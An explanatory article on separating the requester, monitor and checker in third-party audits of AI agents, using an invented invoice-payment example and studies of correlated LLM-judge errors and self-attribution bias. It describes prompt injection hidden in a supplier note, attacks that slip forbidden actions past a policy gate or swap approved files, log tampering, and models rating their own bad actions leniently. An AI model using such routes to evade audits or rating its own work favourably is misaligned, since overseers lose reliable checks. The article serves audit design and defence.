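# Separating the requester, the monitor and the checker in third-party audits of AI systems

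## The parties to an AI audit and the three jobs

An AI audit is a systematic assessment of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or runs it, against criteria fixed in advance. According to Cen and Alur (2024) in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, audits are usually done to test compliance with regulation, certify a system to a standard, check designers' claims about a system, review an organisation's internal practices, or search for vulnerabilities. In a third-party audit, an outsider does this work. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed that developers give such outsiders privileged and secured access to private information to assess claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness. It also conceded that nobody had yet established techniques or best practices for auditing AI systems.

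A third-party audit of an AI system involves three jobs. The requester asks for the verification and states exactly what is in question. The monitor, which may be a person or a piece of software, observes the system and records what it did. The checker compares that record with the rules and reaches a verdict. The auditee is the organisation under audit together with its AI system. Requester, monitor and checker are descriptive names, not established terms. Published protocols divide the work in similar ways but use other names for the parties, and sometimes use one of these names for a different party.

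### First, second and third parties

The terms first-, second- and third-party audit come from quality management. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself. In a second-party audit, a customer or someone else with a direct stake in the organisation's work examines it. In a third-party audit, the examiner is independent of both. In much quality-management usage, however, an outside firm still counts as a second-party auditor if it works purely on a customer's behalf.

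Writers on AI tend to sort auditors by who hires them. Cen and Alur distinguish internal auditors, who come from inside the organisation, from external auditors, who are independent but hired by it, and third-party auditors, who are outsiders it does not hire, such as regulators, journalists or non-profits. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use "third-party" for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that definition would include a colleague from another department, although they argue for assessors from outside the organisation.

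The choice of definition matters because auditees pay for most third-party audits of algorithms today, as Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) observe in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* They score independence from 0 to 3 instead of treating it as a yes-or-no question. Self-review scores 0, a second team in the same reporting line scores 1, and a separate organisation that the auditee pays scores 2. Only an auditor that some other party appoints and pays, and that has enforceable rights of access, scores 3. An auditor that scores 2 is not a third party under Cen and Alur's test. Readers therefore don't learn much from the label "third-party" unless they also know who chose and paid the auditor.

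### Invoice 117, from request to reliance

In an invented example, a company handles purchasing for its customers and has handed part of the work to an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can take actions as well as write text. The agent reads suppliers' invoices and sends payment orders to a bank. Its one rule is that a human must approve any invoice above $10,000 before the agent pays it. Invoice 117 is for $12,400. A customer, whose money pays the suppliers, wants proof that the agent follows the rule. The company and its agent are the auditee, and the customer is the requester. Ghanem and Al-Bander analyse a similar case, the audit of an agent that matches purchase orders, invoices and goods receipts and flags the exceptions.

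The audit starts with the customer's question, which must be more specific than "is your agent under control?" Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable once it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim is true. The customer's claim might be that, for every invoice above $10,000 that the agent paid in March, a named manager had approved that invoice for that amount before the payment. The customer gives the claim and the policy to the checker, an audit firm that the customer selected and the company had no part in hiring. The company agrees to the terms and to the access they require.

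A payment gateway, run by a separate payments firm, does the monitoring. Every approval and payment order must pass through this software, which writes one entry per event. Invoice 117 has three entries: at 10:02 the agent requests approval for $12,400, at 10:40 the manager approves, and at 10:41 the agent sends the payment order. At the end of the month, the payments firm gives the audit firm the ordered list of entries, called the record. The monitor's job does not include judging whether those events were allowed.

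The audit firm picks out each payment on an invoice above $10,000 and looks for an earlier approval that matches it. Written out, the rule is that for every payment *p* on an invoice of more than $10,000 the record must contain an approval *a* such that

invoice(*a*) = invoice(*p*), amount(*a*) = amount(*p*) and time(*a*) < time(*p*),

where "amount" means the full amount of the invoice. (Two payments of $6,200 would therefore not escape the limit.) On the entries above, invoice 117 is compliant. Had the manager approved at 10:55, fourteen minutes after the money left, the verdict would be a violation.

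If a storage fault had instead wiped the gateway's approvals for that hour, the verdict would have to be undecidable. Zhao's worked case, about an agent that emails documents, includes an email whose permission should have been in a server log that was lost in a storage migration. Zhao argues that reporting a violation there would be an error, because permission may have been given even though the record of it is missing.

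The customer asked about the whole of March, though, and a claim about the whole month is much easier to contradict than to support. Under Zhao's decision rule, one authenticated violation contradicts the claim even if other records are missing. If the violation is a missing approval, the approval log must be complete for the relevant period. To support the claim, the checker needs evidence that the record captured every payment in scope, and each of those payments must conform. A clean result on invoice 117 establishes this for only one payment.

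The last step is reliance. The audit firm gives the customer its verdict, the reasons for it and any gaps in the record, and the customer decides whether to renew the contract, ask for a lower limit or insist on the missing log. This decision does not follow automatically from the verdict, since a company can comply fully with a rule that is too lax. The customer may never see the record, which also contains other customers' payments. Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs exist for such cases and can establish a result without disclosing the data behind it.

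### The same jobs under other names

Papers on AI audits borrow terms for these parties and jobs from three older fields. One is accounting, where IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the international standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial statements. Under this standard, a *practitioner* gathers evidence about something for which a *responsible party* is accountable, and expresses a conclusion meant to raise the confidence of *intended users*. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants in England and Wales, lists this three-party relationship among the five elements that the standard requires of an assurance engagement. The standard also names an *engaging party*, which hires the practitioner. In the invoice audit, the customer is both engaging party and intended user. The definition does not prevent the responsible party from hiring the practitioner, which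 is the arrangement that Ghanem and Al-Bander place at grade 2.

Remote attestation is a set of procedures by which one computer learns whether another is in its intended state, for instance running the right software. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the standard vocabulary. It is an Internet Engineering Task Force document, usually cited as RFC 9334. An *attester* produces evidence about itself, a *verifier* appraises the evidence under a policy, and a *relying party* applies its own policy to the result before acting. Cryptography uses only two roles, a *prover* and a *verifier*, and the prover tries to convince the verifier that a statement is true.

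| Job or item | Accounting assurance | Remote attestation | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee | responsible party | attester | prover |
| Requester | engaging party (hires) and intended user (relies) | relying party | no separate role |
| Monitor | no separate role; the practitioner gathers evidence | attesting environment, a component inside the attester | no separate role; the prover supplies the data |
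| Checker | practitioner | verifier | verifier |
| Policy | criteria | appraisal policy for evidence | statement to be proved |
| Record | evidence | evidence | the prover's private input, or "witness" |
| Verdict | conclusion | attestation result | accept or reject |

The match is rough, especially in the monitor's row. Accounting and cryptography have no separate name for the party that observes, and in remote attestation the observing component is inside the device being examined.

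"Verifier" is the word most likely to mislead. In remote attestation and cryptography, it means the checker. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), a framework for audits by zero-knowledge proof, uses it this way for an auditor or regulator who checks a proof from the party under audit. In Rowstron (2026), *Agentic Witnessing*, the Verifier is the requester. It writes true-or-false questions about a private body of data, such as whether a codebase implements the system described in a paper. A separate Auditor, a language model agent running inside secure hardware, inspects the data and answers. A reader who applied the RFC 9334 meaning to that paper would conclude that the Verifier had examined the code, which the system is designed to prevent.

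The term "monitor" is used almost as inconsistently. In *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026), the monitor sits between an agent and its tools and keeps an audit trace for a compliance reviewer. That is monitoring in the sense used for invoice 117, but this monitor also blocks events that break the rules, so it does some of the checker's work. The "Audit Agents" in *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) monitor an existing log and compare it with a specification of what the agent was supposed to do, which is checking.

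Other papers divide the parties differently. *Attestable Audits* (2025) has a model provider, an auditor and a user. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) has four principals: the agency that evaluates the grant proposals, the provider of its model, the applicant, and an auditor who handles appeals. The agency and the model provider share the auditee's role. Two more terms vary in meaning between fields. A "claim" in RFC 9334 is a single piece of asserted information in the evidence, whereas Zhao uses the word for the statement that the whole audit tests. In accounting, an "attestation engagement" is one where someone other than the practitioner makes the first measurement against the criteria, and it is unrelated to signed evidence from hardware.

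In all these schemes a role is a job and need not be a separate organisation. Birkholz and colleagues say that one entity can hold several roles and several entities can share one, and they describe a variant in which the relying party and the verifier run on the same machine. Third-party audits give the jobs to different parties so that nobody with a stake in the answer can produce it alone.

### Trust assumptions, signatures, hashes and commitments

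At every hand-off in the invoice audit, data could change or go missing, or somebody has to take another party's word. A *trust assumption* is a statement about a party or component that the audit does not test, but that must be true for the verdict to mean what it appears to mean. For example, the customer assumes that no payment can bypass the gateway and that only the manager uses the manager's account. If either assumption is false, the audit can still finish and produce a wrong verdict with no sign of error, so careful protocol designers write their assumptions down. Ghanem and Al-Bander state three: that nobody has compromised the secure hardware or the outside witness to the logs, that the parties do not collude through channels the scheme leaves out, and that whatever the parties disclose about their models' origins is true. Cryptographic proofs also depend on assumptions. *Show Me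 You Comply* describes its proofs as moving trust from the honesty of the audited party to the soundness of the mathematics and the link between the proof and the actual file or model.

A *digital signature* lets a reader confirm where a message came from and that nobody has changed it since. The signer holds two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer computes a signature from the message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can test whether the signature and message belong together. If the payments firm signs each gateway entry and someone at the purchasing company later changes $12,400 to $2,400, the test fails. The reader must already know whose public key it is, so systems keep a protected store of accepted keys, which Birkholz and colleagues call trust anchors. A false entry signed with the right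 key still passes the test, so a valid signature does not show that the message is true.

A *hash* is a short string of fixed length that a public function computes from data of any length. SHA-256, the function in Rowstron's design, always returns 256 bits. The same input gives the same output every time, while changing a single digit of an invoice gives an output that looks unrelated, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Two parties can therefore compare hashes instead of whole files. Hashes can also link the entries of a log. Rowstron computes

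*H*ᵢ = *H*(*H*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *q*ᵢ ‖ *a*ᵢ),

where *q*ᵢ is the checker's *i*-th query to the auditee's data, *a*ᵢ is the answer, *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining end to end. Because each hash goes into the next, altering an early answer alters every later hash. Someone who controls the entire chain can still change an entry and recompute everything after it, so an outsider has to hold an earlier hash, a checkpoint, for the comparison to catch the change.

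A *commitment* is a short value that a party publishes now to fix data it may reveal later. The simplest kind is a hash. If the payments firm publishes the hash of its March log on 1 April and hands over the log in May, the audit firm can recompute the hash to check whether the log has changed. However, a bare hash can leak short secrets. An invoice in whole dollars below $100,000 has fewer than 100,000 possible amounts, so anyone could hash them all and find the match. The usual remedy is to hash the message *m* together with a long random number *r*, giving *c* = *H*(*m* ‖ *r*), and to keep *r* secret until the reveal.

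The order of steps in an audit matters. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a scheme for proving that a model really computed a given answer. The party running the model must fix its account of the computation before it can learn which parts the auditor will test, so it cannot prepare only those parts. The paper also notes that a commitment to a model covers one set of weights, the numbers that make up the model, but does not show whether the product sold under the model's name uses those weights. If the party that registers the name also runs the model, someone else has to check that the name and the weights match.

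## Why the jobs are divided, and when dividing them helps

The invoice audit could run with fewer parties. The customer itself could read the gateway's log, or the company could keep the log and check its own work. Each change saves money but lets through a different kind of wrong answer. A separate party can also add very little, because two parties with different owners may still make the same mistakes.

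### Four mergers and what each permits

A customer that takes over the checker's job has little reason to be lenient, since its own money pays the suppliers, but it may be too harsh. If it wants a way out of the contract, it can read the record first and decide what the rule means afterwards. Suppose one supplier sent two invoices of $6,000 in March. Neither needed approval under a rule about invoices above $10,000, but the customer could decide that they were really a single purchase of $12,000 and announce a violation. An honest customer could do this without noticing that it had changed the rule. Giving a fixed claim and policy to an outside checker prevents the customer from reinterpreting the rule after reading the record, and from seeing other customers' payments.

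The payments firm could also issue the verdict, merging the monitor with the checker. This is normal in software. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026), which presents algorithms for testing language models against rules about the order of events, defines a monitor as the program that computes the verdict. An auditor can also use that program on an old log by running it on longer and longer stretches of the log. The problem arises when one organisation does both jobs. Suppose the gateway fails for an hour and payments go through unlogged. A firm that only records has to hand over a log with an hour missing, which the audit firm can compare with the bank statement. If the firm also judges, it can report "compliant" without mentioning the gap. Its honest mistakes are also harder to find, because nobody outside the firm has a record to recheck. In *Verifiability-First Agents*, the Audit Agents that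 do the checking take their facts from a separate recording layer.

If the company keeps the log, the auditee is its own monitor. A manager who approved invoice 117 at 10:55, after the money had left, can change the time to 10:40. The audit firm then applies the rule correctly to a false record. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat this as a fault class of its own in their procurement case, and they conclude that a better checker cannot close it. What helps is a record that the operator cannot alter unseen, kept by an outside monitor or protected by signatures and outside checkpoints. (None of these helps if a payment never passes through the gateway, which is a problem of coverage.)

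The last merger combines the auditee and the checker. The company asks its agent whether the agent's own payments followed the rule, and would like the answer to be yes. The agent may also be biased. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found such bias in tests of ten language models on coding and tool-use tasks. The paper uses "monitor" for a model that rates actions, which is the checker's job here. The models rated actions either in a fresh conversation, where a user presented the action, or as a follow-up in the conversation where the model had just taken it.

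Ratings were more favourable in the follow-up, and those for bad actions rose the most. For code patches, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch was rated above a randomly chosen broken one (the AUROC) was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 in the follow-up, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response. In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a malicious instruction. Merely telling the model that it had written the patch did not have this effect, and a larger reasoning budget did not reliably reduce the bias.

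A fresh conversation therefore removes this bias with almost no extra work. However, the model is the same, so it still has whatever gap in its knowledge or training produced the mistake.

### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

Let the company's own controls and the audit firm each miss a given fault with probability *p*. Write a 1 for each party that misses the fault and a 0 for each that catches it. Each of these variables has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and their covariance is P(both miss) − *p*². The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the variance, which gives

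P(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.2, the result depends heavily on ρ:

| Correlation ρ | Both miss | Share of the first party's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0% |

At ρ = 1 the customer has paid for a second review that catches nothing new. If the parties miss with different probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the general form is

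P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The same reasoning shows what a whole panel is worth. Take *n* reviewers with equal miss rates, where every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average miss is

(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ],

while *m* fully independent reviewers would have variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of reviewers,

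*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Survey statisticians have long used this formula for samples whose members resemble each other. As *n* grows, *n*ₑ approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 no number of reviewers is worth more than two independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured ρ, the average correlation between judges' errors, for nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items each labelled by 100 people. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the human majority's. The average correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with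 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges with the same error rates. On two other datasets, the best judge was more accurate than the panel.

These models were labelling sentences, and people disagreed about many of the items, so the figure of 2.18 may not apply to audits of payments. It does show that using models from seven families does not guarantee nearly independent errors.

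### Shared components and common-cause misses

A common-cause miss is a fault that two parties overlook for the same reason. In one of Ghanem and Al-Bander's examples, a supplier hides an instruction in a note, and the instruction makes the purchasing agent drop an exception it should have raised. The hidden instruction is a prompt injection, text that a model wrongly obeys as a command. If the checker uses a model from the same family and reads the same note, the instruction will tend to work on it too.

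They model this with a method from reliability engineering. Suppose auditee and checker share *m* components, such as a model family, alignment data, tool connectors, safety filters or hosting. For a given type of fault, shared component *i* makes both parties miss with probability γᵢ. If the components act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

γ = 1 − (1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)…(1 − γₘ).

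Otherwise each party misses on its own with probability *q*. Then

*p* = γ + (1 − γ)*q*,

P(both miss) = γ + (1 − γ)*q*²,

and putting these into the two-reviewer formula gives ρ = γ(1 − *q*)/*p*. For instance, γ = 0.1 and *q* = 1/9 give the same *p* of 0.2 as before, with ρ ≈ 0.44 and a joint miss rate of 11.1%. A third party that shares the same components brings this down only to 10.1%, and no number of them can bring it below 10%. Two parties that share nothing would both miss only 4% of the time.

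The beta factor, γ/*p*, is the fraction of a reviewer's misses that have a common cause. Ghanem and Al-Bander use Kohli's panel to infer a beta factor of about 0.46 for models from different vendors. The expected range for diverse programmable electronics under the safety standard IEC 61508 is roughly 0.005 to 0.05.

Their model sets the correlation to zero when the parties share nothing, which is too optimistic because some cases, such as a blurred scan of an invoice, are hard for everybody. In 1986, Knight and Leveson found that 27 programs written independently to one specification failed together far more often than independence would predict. The model's lower bound on the joint miss rate is also uncertain. Ghanem and Al-Bander, citing a replication by Taiko Toeda, show that two explanations can fit the same pairwise data but imply different joint miss rates for larger panels. If each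 reviewer misses 10% of faults (*p* = 0.1) and the correlation between any two reviewers is about 0.44 (ρ ≈ 0.44), nine reviewers all miss the same 4.64% of faults when shared components cause the correlation, but only 0.94% when differences in fault difficulty cause it. Only tests with three or more reviewers can distinguish the two explanations.

Shared definitions can do as much harm as shared models. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a data pipeline that compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit. The pipeline computed each published number twice, once in Python from the source files and once with database queries, and reported an error if the results differed. Both methods found 932 objects that one catalogue listed as in orbit and the other did not. A later check against the objects' full histories put the number at 220. Both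 methods had used the same interpretation of one catalogue's status codes, which took "docked" to mean "still in orbit". They therefore counted Gemini 8, which docked with another vehicle and later landed, as a contradiction between the catalogues.

An audit firm would be in the same position if it imported the purchasing company's table of what counts as a valid approval, however different its software. Asking for independence may not help either. Rovai showed the faulty code to three models from one family and had them write a second count 75 times, in most cases explicitly asking for independence or banning shared code. Of the 75 programs, 72 returned the wrong number, 932. Adding the catalogue's definitions to the prompt made almost no difference, as 29 of 30 programs still returned the wrong number. This was a single task, and the models could not look anything up, so the results don't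 give a general rate. The programs had new names and comments citing the documentation, and a reviewer who read them without running them on test cases would have taken them for separate work.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one model. Two reviews by that same model, each in a fresh session, together found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by a strong model from another developer raised the share to 56.7%. Two reviews by the strong outside model did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the 4.1-point difference was not statistically significant. The gain may therefore have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap model from another developer scored no higher than the original model did in a fresh session.

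The headline pair was also among the best that Song could form from repeated runs (mixed pairs ranged from 44.7% to 56.7%, same-model pairs from 30.0% to 42.7%). Nobody checked by hand whether the automatic scoring matched findings to errors correctly. The experiment gives moderate support for mixing models, if the second model is good at the job.

### Three grades of independence and the weakest link

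An audit can fail because of who pays the auditor, shared technical components or altered evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander score control of the auditor on a scale from 0 to 3, with a corresponding scale for each of the other two risks. They call whoever controls the auditor its *principal* and the technical components its *substrate*.

| Grade | Principal: who controls the auditor? | Substrate: what does it share with the auditee? | Evidence: who could have altered it undetected? |
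|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The auditee reviews itself | Same model, prompts, filters, tools and hosting | The agent, which wrote its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | A different model version, but shared tools, filters or hosting | The operator or the provider of the logs, but not the agent |
| 2 | A separate firm that the auditee pays | At most a shared cloud; different model family, vendor and tools | The provider, but only by inventing an entry before signing it |
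| 3 | An auditor that another party appoints and pays | No learned component; separate route to the data | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware or the proof system |

If either side keeps its components secret, the substrate grade cannot exceed 1. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so a regulator's auditor that runs the auditee's model on the agent's account of itself gets 0. The argument for this rule is that a dishonest auditee needs to exploit only one weakness. A captured auditor will approve false claims, a checker with the auditee's blind spots misses the same problems, and altered evidence can support a false account. In the invoice audit, the customer chose the audit firm and a fixed rule does the matching, which could earn a 3 for each. If the payments firm neither signs its entries nor lodges a checkpoint with an outsider, the evidence would still probably earn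 a 1, and so would the audit overall.

To see how much the grades might matter, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated how often different audits of a procurement agent would catch and report a fault that the agent had missed. One was a conventional internal audit with a real audit team, a second agent from the same model family, and ordinary provider logs. It would catch and report 5.9% of faults involving a hidden instruction or a duplicate invoice, and none involving an operator who rewrites the log or secret coordination between the two agents.

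The 5.9% comes from a model, not field data. It is the product of a 9.9% chance that the second agent catches what the first missed and an assumed probability of 0.6 that an internal team reports what it finds. The 9.9% follows from an assumed miss rate of 0.10 and an assumed beta factor of 0.90 for AI models of the same family. Varying the beta factor from 0.80 to 0.95 and the reporting probability from 0.4 to 0.8 gave results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The zeros do not depend on either value, because they follow from the assumption that ordinary logs hold no trace of those two kinds of fault. The calculation also leaves out anything the human auditors would find themselves, so it does not estimate how well real internal audits perform.

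The comparisons between configurations are more useful than the percentages. In the model, an external firm that uses the auditee's model family on tamper-evident records catches 8.9% of faults in its worst class. An internal team with unrelated tools and hardware-attested records catches 51.6%, or 30.6% under a less generous assumption about those tools. On these assumptions, changing the checker's components helps more than changing its employer. That result depends heavily on the reporting probability, which a company determined to suppress a finding could push well below 0.6.

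The weakest-link rule had mixed results in Ghanem and Al-Bander's own tests. Across all 64 combinations of grades, averaging the three grades overstated the worst-case protection in 92.2% of cases, while taking the minimum did so in 26.6%. But a grade of 1 could mean worst-case detection anywhere from 0% to 51.6%, and a 2 for evidence isn't necessarily worth as much as a 2 for the principal. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require auditors to publish all three grades, and a customer should read them separately.

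### Dividing duties inside an agent system

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measures the benefits and drawbacks of a related arrangement, in which one operator divides the work of a single agent system among several components. It puts four roles between an agent and the computer it controls. A planner drafts each action, a policy gate allows or refuses it, an executor runs the allowed actions, and an auditor reviews the log afterwards. The gate does a checker's work before the action rather than after it, so this arrangement is a form of prevention rather than a third-party audit.

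Jing tested the system against 117 attacks that disguised a forbidden action, for example by writing a file path in an unusual form. Jing counted a request for human approval as granted, because an agent working alone might approve its own request.

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No division of duties | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that matches text patterns | 43.6% | 0% |
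| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles plus a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox is a part of the operating system that limits which files a program can touch, regardless of what the gate decides. It accounts for all of the last drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%, so the roles account only for the fall to 30.8%. Telling a model to ask permission before doing anything dangerous was much less effective than either. Three commercial models given that instruction let through between 89.8% and 100% of a smaller set of 59 attacks.

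The 7.7% figure relies on a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran the relevant attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6%) took effect. The similar rate doesn't confirm the simulation, because none of these five attacks was among the five it had predicted would succeed. All the tests ran on one Windows machine.

The refusals of legitimate work, 6 tasks out of 54, came from a mismatch between two roles, the gate and the sandbox. The gate allowed writing to the workspace and a temporary folder, while the sandbox allowed writing only to the session's working directory. Each followed its own rule, so the gate approved tasks that the sandbox then blocked.

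Attackers can use such gaps too. In an early version, an agent could get a file approved and then swap its contents before the executor ran it. With invoice 117, an attacker would do the same by changing the payee's bank account between the approval at 10:40 and the payment at 10:41. Jing had the executor compare the file's hash with the approved version's, and the share of tampering and credential attacks that were blocked rose from 61.3% to 90.3%.

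### The case against division

Every extra party adds expense and delay, and a redundant one can even raise the error rate. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an analysis, also by Toeda, of two checks in a row where the second misses everything that the first missed. Suppose the first check passes 1,000 payments, of which 20 break the rule. The second check passes those 20 again and wrongly holds back 98 of the good ones. That leaves 20 bad payments among 902, so the error rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%, and somebody has to sort out 98 false alarms. The independence model's figures, including the 5.9%, leave out that extra work.

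Outsiders also know less. In Song's experiment, other developers' models sometimes reported that a real tool or feature did not exist, apparently because they had not encountered it in training. The original model in a fresh session scored higher than every outside model on code, but lower than all of them on documents. An audit firm can have a similar problem. If a manager approved an invoice by telephone during an outage, a colleague would know to look for the call, but the firm would see only a payment without an approval.

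But having less context can also help a reviewer. Khullar's team found that the conversation in which a model acted is a source of bias. In Song's experiment, reviewers that never saw the original request did about as well as those that did, and the two weaker models scored slightly higher without it, though nobody tested those differences for significance. The sensible compromise is to let the company submit missing context as evidence, with a source the checker can verify, but give it no say in the verdict.

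Unclear responsibility is harder to fix. Suppose someone else used the manager's account to approve invoice 117. The payments firm recorded the account name correctly, the audit firm correctly matched the approval to the payment, and the customer assumed that one of them had confirmed who was using the account. The verdict is wrong even though nobody did their own job badly. Jing's system has a smaller version of this problem. When nobody answers a request for human approval, it expires as a refusal, which is logged without an individual's name. Ghanem and Al-Bander require the opinion to be signed by a named person who has the authority to withhold it. That person answers for the verdict, but the contract must also name the party responsible for each assumption behind it.

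A customer that can afford only some of the separations should start by taking the record out of the company's hands, since no checker can find a violation that the company has erased without trace. A short program can compare the record with a rule as exact as the one on invoices above $10,000, and anyone with the record can rerun it. Merging the requester and checker then does little harm, as long as the customer fixed the rule beforehand and is allowed to see the data. If the policy instead required payments to be "reasonable", the verdict would depend on judgement, and the customer would have much more reason to pay for a separate checker that does not run on the company's model.

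## The requester: setting the question and choosing the checker

Fixing the rule beforehand takes care. Suppose the purchasing company's brochure promises that "the agent follows our payment rules". This is too vague to check, so the requester has to replace it with a claim that could turn out to be false. The requester also has to find a checker who gains nothing from either answer.

### Four things to fix before the check

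For the brochure's promise, the customer could fill in the four parts of Zhao's definition of an auditable claim like this:

| What to fix | What the customer writes |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Payment policy, version 3: a named manager approves each invoice above $10,000, for its full amount, before any payment on it |
| Actions and period | Every payment the agent made on such an invoice from 1 to 31 March |
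| Records and their writers | Gateway log (the payments firm), bank statement (the bank), invoices (the suppliers) |
| Decision rule | One payment without an earlier matching approval contradicts the claim, if the approval log is complete. Support requires a match for every payment and a gateway log that agrees with the bank statement. Anything else is undecidable |

The version number matters because policies change. If the company raised its limit to $15,000 in April, then without a version number it could defend an unapproved March payment of $12,000 by pointing to the current policy.

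The records must also be obtainable. Zhao borrows this condition from ISAE 3000, under which a practitioner asks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before accepting an engagement. The gateway log belongs to the payments firm, so the customer needs a contract that obliges the firm to release it.

Zhao also proves a result that lets a requester test its list of records in advance. If two versions of March would leave the same records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other, a checker that reads only those records must give the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in one version and "contradicted" in the other, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". If the customer named only the agent's own log, the company could leave out an unapproved payment, and the log would look the same as if the payment had never been made. Even a careful checker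 could never support the claim from that log alone. The bank statement is on the list because it would show the payment.

The decision rule must also cover missing evidence. Zhao wants auditors to report a lost log as a record-keeping failure, separate from the verdict, but leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the needed evidence. The customer should settle that in the contract, because if an undecidable verdict has no consequences for the company, a company that knows of a violation is better off losing the log.

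Someone must also carry the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the null hypothesis works like a legal presumption and whoever wants to overturn it has to supply the evidence. This matters most when a checker can only sample. Suppose the claim is that fewer than 1% of payments break the rule, and the checker draws *n* payments at random from a very large number. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no violation would be

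P(clean sample) = 0.99ⁿ.

If 1% of a company's payments are noncompliant, a random sample of 50 still has a 61% chance of being clean, so a clean sample of that size is weak evidence of compliance. If the customer presumes compliance, the company still passes, because nothing has overturned the presumption. If the customer presumes noncompliance and accepts at most a 5% risk of wrongly clearing a company at the 1% rate, the checker needs 299 clean payments. The same 50 payments can therefore clear the company or leave its claim unproven, depending on which presumption the customer chose before anyone drew the sample.

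### How a narrower wording lets the same agent pass

Suppose the March records contain three bad payments. The agent paid invoice 131, for $14,000, in two instalments of $7,000 without any approval. It paid invoice 138, for $18,000, an hour before the manager approved it. For invoice 144, for $11,500, somebody clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but no manager approved the payment through the gateway. Any of these contradicts the customer's claim. Small changes of wording remove them one at a time:

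| Narrower wording | What now passes |
|---|---|
| A manager approved every *payment* above $10,000 beforehand | Invoice 131, since neither instalment is above the limit |
| Every paid invoice above $10,000 *has* a manager's approval | Invoice 138, since the late approval counts |
| A *user confirmed* every invoice above $10,000 before payment | Invoice 144, since the click counts |

With all three changes, the claim becomes "a user has confirmed every payment above $10,000". The same agent now passes the audit with the same records, and most readers of the brochure would not notice the difference.

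The confirmation click example follows Zhao's worked case, in which an agent emails a document to a press address after someone confirms it in the chat interface. The policy requires an approval from a separate server that names the recipient and the attachment. The server's complete log contains no such approval, so the email breaks the policy. The click shows only that the agent's interface recorded an event under somebody's account.

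Some narrowing of the claim is unavoidable. Zhao narrows the statement "a person approves every external email" to a claim about emails with attachments sent in March under version 3 of one policy. The new claim also lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. Zhao argues that asking people to approve every action separately may encourage them to accept whatever the machine proposes. The worksheet keeps the original statement beside the rewritten claim and lists what no record could settle, such as what the approver understood. Customers should insist on seeing both wordings next to the verdict. However, Zhao's case is an invented teaching example, and nobody has yet tested whether the worksheet helps auditors reach better verdicts.

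### What others must trust the requester to do

People who rely on a verdict trust the requester to have asked about what matters to them. This is easy when a customer pays for an audit for its own use, because the customer suffers if the question is too weak. It is harder when a developer commissions an audit of its own model and shows the result to the public. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the companies with the most capable models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of these audits. They warn that a narrow scope lets a company technically keep its commitments while leaving serious risks unexamined.

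Their remedy is to let auditors choose their own methods and measures, and widen the inquiry when new problems appear. They also recommend pre-registration, the scientific practice of publishing the questions, measures and criteria for success before the results are known. These recommendations are in tension, but they are compatible if the checker gives a verdict on the fixed claim and separately reports anything else it discovers. If the audit firm notices that the agent pays one supplier twice, it should tell the customer, but that finding shouldn't change the verdict about approvals to a violation.

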